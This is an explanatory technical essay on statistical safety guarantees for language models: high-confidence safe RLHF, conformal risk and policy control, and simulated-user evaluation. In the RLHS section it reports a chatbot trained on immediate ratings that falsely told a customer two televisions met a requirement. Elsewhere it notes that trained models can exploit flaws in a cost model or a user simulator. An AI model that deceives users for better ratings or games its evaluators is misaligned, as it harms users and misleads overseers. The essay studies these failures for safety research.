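In their main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran 30 trials, each with 1,000 resampled training records, and none produced a model that was unsafe when measured with the cost model on a large held-out dataset.

Thirty successes rule out failure rates above about 9.5% at 95% confidence (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), only just below the permitted 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the results would have been the same without it.

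The inflated training constraint may explain this. With 128 responses per batch and 4,000 test prompts, for example, K is about 0.50, so the average cost has to be half a standard deviation below τ during training. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a model that meets the training constraint will almost always pass.

A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training records and 4,000 for the safety test. It compared thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The high-confidence method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The experiment ran only one trial per threshold, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for either method.

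Chittepu and colleagues also asked another language model to compare answers to 100 prompts. It judged the high-confidence model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This difference is borderline statistically significant. The helpfulness result was clearer, with the high-confidence model's answer judged more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

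### What a bound on the harm score covers

The threshold τ = 0 means something different in the two methods. Dai and colleagues had labellers mark each response as safe or unsafe, and they trained the cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left out this part of the training and used only comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not their level. For example, adding 5 to every cost would leave every predicted preference unchanged. A developer who uses their version therefore has to find out which threshold corresponds to acceptable behaviour, for instance by having people label responses at several cost levels.

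The cost model can also be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), one of several later attempts to improve it, reports that the Safe RLHF cost model largely failed a benchmark that tests whether a scorer responds to the meaning of a request or only to keywords. Suppose a scorer detects 60% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms. If a bound shows that it flags at most 3% of responses, as many as 5% could still be harmful.

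Testing on new prompts doesn't fix this, because the developer uses the same cost model for training and for scoring the test. Training rewards any response that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless, so the finished model may produce more of these than the original did. The developer could check by having people label a random sample of the finished model's test responses. If they find no harm in 299 responses, the share of harmful ones is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the labellers can recognise harm.

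An average cost can also hide a few terrible responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. They measure how far the new model's cost is below the reference model's at each quantile, count increases as zero, and require the total improvement to reach a set level. In tests, the resulting models were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

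Because the measure counts cost increases as zero, it can show an improvement even when the worst responses get worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 2, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest. The measured improvement is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, even though the cost of the worst 5% of responses has risen from 2 to 20. The paper also includes a version that gives more weight to high-cost quantiles. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the improvement in this example would be zero. Neither version includes a high-confidence test of the finished model.

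### Choosing a setting with conformal risk control

When a new model fails a safety test, its developer may still be able to use part of what the model has learned. Conformal policy control makes this possible by limiting how far the new model can depart from a safe one. It builds on conformal risk control, a method for choosing a single setting from data.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ for which higher values are more cautious. In one example, a program marks the pixels of a medical image that may show a tumour. A higher λ makes it mark more pixels, and the loss is the share of tumour pixels it misses. With n calibration records, losses between 0 and B, and a limit α, the method picks the lowest λ that satisfies

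(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B counts the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means the next case could equally well have been any of the n + 1. It also requires that a more cautious setting never increase the loss on any individual case.

The guarantee can fail without that second condition. Suppose there are 20 calibration records, a limit of 0.10, and 100 settings that each cause harm in 20% of cases, independently of one another, plus a final setting that never causes harm. A harmful setting satisfies the formula if it causes harm in at most one of the 20 records, which happens 6.9% of the time. With 100 such settings, at least one almost always satisfies it, as when the lender tests policies until one passes. The expected loss is therefore about 0.20, twice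 the limit.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that with m settings and n records, the expected loss exceeds the limit α by at most an amount of order √(ln m/n), if the most cautious setting has an expected loss of at most α. For 100 settings and losses between 0 and 1, their formula bounds the excess at 0.056 with 1,000 records and 0.018 with 10,000. To keep the expected loss within α, a developer can aim for a limit that much lower, as long as the most cautious setting meets the lower limit too. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives guarantees for stable procedures, whose choice hardly changes when one record changes.

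### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, apply this idea to policies. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and a new policy π_new that somebody has optimised but not tested. A cap κ limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

π_κ(a|x) is proportional to min(π_new(a|x), κπ₀(a|x)).

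For a very small κ the result is the safe policy, and for a large κ it is the new one.

The lending example shows how the cap works. Suppose loans do harm, so that savings fail to grow for 60% of approved applicants and 40% of refused ones. The old policy approves applicants with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8. The loss is 1 if savings fail to grow, and the lender sets a limit of α = 0.52.

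| Cap κ | Approval probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.543 |
| 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.560 |

The lender does not know the last column, so it estimates each value from the old policy's records with importance weights. It starts with the lowest cap, raises it step by step, and stops before the first value at which

(weighted sum of losses + w_max × B)/(sum of weights + w_max) > α,

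where w_max is the largest weight the next case could have. With 1,000 typical records, the left-hand side at κ = 0.6 is 0.5206, so the lender would stop just below 0.6.

The lender can carry out the capped policy by rejection sampling. It draws a decision from the old policy, keeps it with probability min(1, π_new/(κπ₀)), and draws again if it discards the decision. With κ = 0.6, it keeps every approval and two-thirds of refusals, so it approves 60% of the time. For a language model, this means generating a response, comparing its probability under both models, and showing it to the user only if it is accepted. When the cap is high, drawing from the new policy and accepting with probability min(1, κπ₀/π_new) is more efficient.

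### The cost of choosing the cap from the data

The lender chooses the cap by looking at the same records that it uses to estimate the loss. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss under the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures stability. It is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record takes the place of another. If a swap moves the lender's cap by 1% on average, the bound is 0.52 + 0.52 × 0.01 = 0.525. If it moves the cap by 10%, the bound is 0.572, which is higher than the new policy's own expected loss. To state a definite limit, a developer needs a value for ε as well as for α.

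The theorem also requires exact weights. After several policy changes, computing an exact weight means summing over every order in which the records could have arisen, which takes far too long. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample, so the theorem does not strictly cover the version they tested. The method also requires support, computable action probabilities and a stable mix of situations.

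Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on two kinds of problem:

- **Active learning.** A program repeatedly chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. An artificial rule made some records off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, the predictions were better than without a limit.
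- **Sequence design.** A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that no cell could produce. Without control, infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept their share near the chosen limit. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

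In both cases, a violation wasted an attempt and was visible at once. A limit that allows more than 60% of attempts to fail can make sense for a search program but not for decisions about people.

A third experiment, on medical questions, used the paper's related method for choosing thresholds and did not change the policy. The data were existing answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which GPT-4o had already divided into separate claims. The method chose a confidence threshold and deleted the claims below it, to keep the share of false claims among the rest within a set limit. It met every limit tested. It also kept at least as many true claims as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more.

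### Acceptable on average or with high probability

High-confidence safe RLHF and conformal policy control provide different guarantees. R, the true expected loss of the policy that a procedure returns, depends on which records the procedure receives.

| Promise | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | Any loss in a share δ of cases |
| On average | E[R] ≤ α | Frequent small violations, if other cases compensate |

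Suppose ten hospitals each calibrate a system with α = 0.10. If nine have a loss of 0.08 and the tenth has a loss of 0.28, the average is 0.10 and the second promise holds. With δ = 0.1, the first promise would allow nine hospitals to have a loss of 0.10 and the tenth to have a loss of 1, for an average of 0.19.

A developer can convert a high-probability guarantee into an average guarantee, or the reverse, but the resulting limit is looser. For losses between 0 and 1, a high-probability guarantee implies an average of at most α + δ(1 − α), or 0.145 when α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. For the reverse conversion, Markov's inequality gives Pr(R > 0.10) ≤ E[R]/0.10, so a developer with only an average guarantee would have to limit the average to 0.005 to be 95% sure of a loss of at most 0.10.

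In the tumour experiment, the guarantee limited the average loss to 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a mean loss of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 0.10. Part of the variation between splits comes from measuring each loss on only 781 images.

With 1,000 records, the lender would likewise choose a cap above 0.6 nearly half the time and so exceed the limit of 0.52, usually by a point or two. A safety test with δ = 0.05 would add a margin of about 0.026 to the estimated loss. It could not approve even the old policy from 1,000 typical records, because the policy's estimated loss of 0.50 plus the margin would exceed 0.52. Conformal policy control avoids this problem by assuming that the old policy is acceptable.

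An average guarantee suits an organisation that calibrates many systems and can tolerate a bad result in a few of them. A lender that calibrates once and applies the result to 100,000 people has more reason to ask for a high-probability guarantee, because if its records happen to be misleading, all 100,000 bear the consequences.

### Satisfied users with worse outcomes

Both methods limit a score for each response or action. A chatbot can score well while the user's situation gets worse. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with chatbots that give shopping advice.

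A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation does not yet know whether the product is good, so the rating depends on how good they expect it to be. The chatbot has just influenced that expectation. Training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for making customers optimistic. In the experiments, a chatbot trained this way falsely told a customer that two televisions had the required resolution.

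Liang and colleagues instead collect ratings after a simulated outcome:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A second language model, or the same one, simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks a feature.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the conversation.

The simulation may be inaccurate, but it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by creating false hopes.

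In simulated shopping, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while their real benefit fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online, each of whom needed a product that met a given requirement. Benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for a suitable one, the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

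| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot would have passed a safety test that required an average immediate rating of at least 3.5, because with about 100 people per chatbot, the 95% lower bound on its average rating is 3.58. But the 95% upper bound on its average benefit is −0.02, so its users would probably have done better to buy nothing. These bounds treat the participants as independent, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, so the true uncertainty is larger.

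The participants role-played in an imaginary shop and learned the outcome within minutes. For a chatbot that gives borrowers financial advice, the simulation would have to predict two years of their finances.

### Whole conversations with simulated users

Harm can also build up over a conversation in which each response is acceptable. A borrower might get reasonable answers about each of several small loans but end up with too much debt. A developer can detect this by scoring the whole conversation, but the test then needs someone to supply the user's messages. Recorded messages don't work because a real borrower's second question depends on the first answer.

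Recent training methods use a language model to simulate the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on user behaviour, freezes it, and then trains an agent with it to earn a reward for the whole conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators on logs of real conversations to produce a user's private reaction and a score for every response. The developer uses those scores as rewards, which more than halves the computation for a training run because no separate model has to judge the responses.

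A safety test could use the same set-up. The new chatbot would hold 4,000 conversations with simulated users, and the developer would calculate a bound on the average score per conversation. The developer would not need importance weights, however long the conversations were, but the bound would apply only to simulated users.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from a customer-service benchmark that normally simulates this role. They then compared these people with 31 simulators on an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake.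 This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than with people. Simulators also rated the agents too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were inflated by 18% of the scale.

Better language models were not reliably better user simulators, and training a model specifically to simulate users did not solve the problem either. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents UserLM-8b, a model trained to behave like a user, as more realistic than an assistant model playing the part, but UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, though combining simulators with different strengths narrowed it.

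As with a surrogate, a lower bound on success with real users requires subtracting a limit on the simulator's error from the bound on simulated success. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by 0.096 on average across tasks of different difficulty. The difference between groups of people was 0.081, so much of that gap may be chance. With another simulator, trained to sound human, the difference was 0.22. If the lower bound on simulated success were 0.79 and the error at most 0.10, the developer could claim a lower bound of 0.69 for real users.

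These errors are averages for one agent, but the developer needs an upper bound on the error for the agent under test. An agent trained against a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws, such as objecting less often than real users do, so the error can grow during training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people. To get that bound, the developer would need to repeat the comparison with real users after training.

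### What a bound on later outcomes would need

Suppose the lender wants to show that its new chatbot does not reduce the share of borrowers whose savings grow over two years. It can test this directly by offering the new chatbot to a random half of borrowers, keeping the old one for the rest, and comparing the share in each group whose savings have grown two years later. Because assignment is random, the lender does not need to weight each response. It cannot show the same thing by scoring individual responses, or by simulating conversations with borrowers unless there is a known bound on the simulator's error.

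The sample size is the number of borrowers, not conversations, because a borrower who has 50 conversations still has only one savings outcome. If half of borrowers normally see their savings grow, the lender might want 95% confidence that the new chatbot lowers this share by no more than two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of passing a chatbot that has no effect, it would then need about 7,700 borrowers in each group.

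If the lender used old conversations and outcomes instead of running the trial, it would need a weight for each borrower's entire history. Even if each response's ratio were capped at 1.2, a borrower with 50 responses could have a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Conformal policy control also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, but advice that changes a borrower's finances will change what that borrower asks next.

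A trial's result applies to the version of the chatbot that borrowers used. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the two-year outcomes will be for a version no longer in use. The lender would have to keep the tested version in service or justify a limit on how much outcomes could differ between versions. It can still use the per-response test before the trial to screen out chatbots that give plainly harmful answers.
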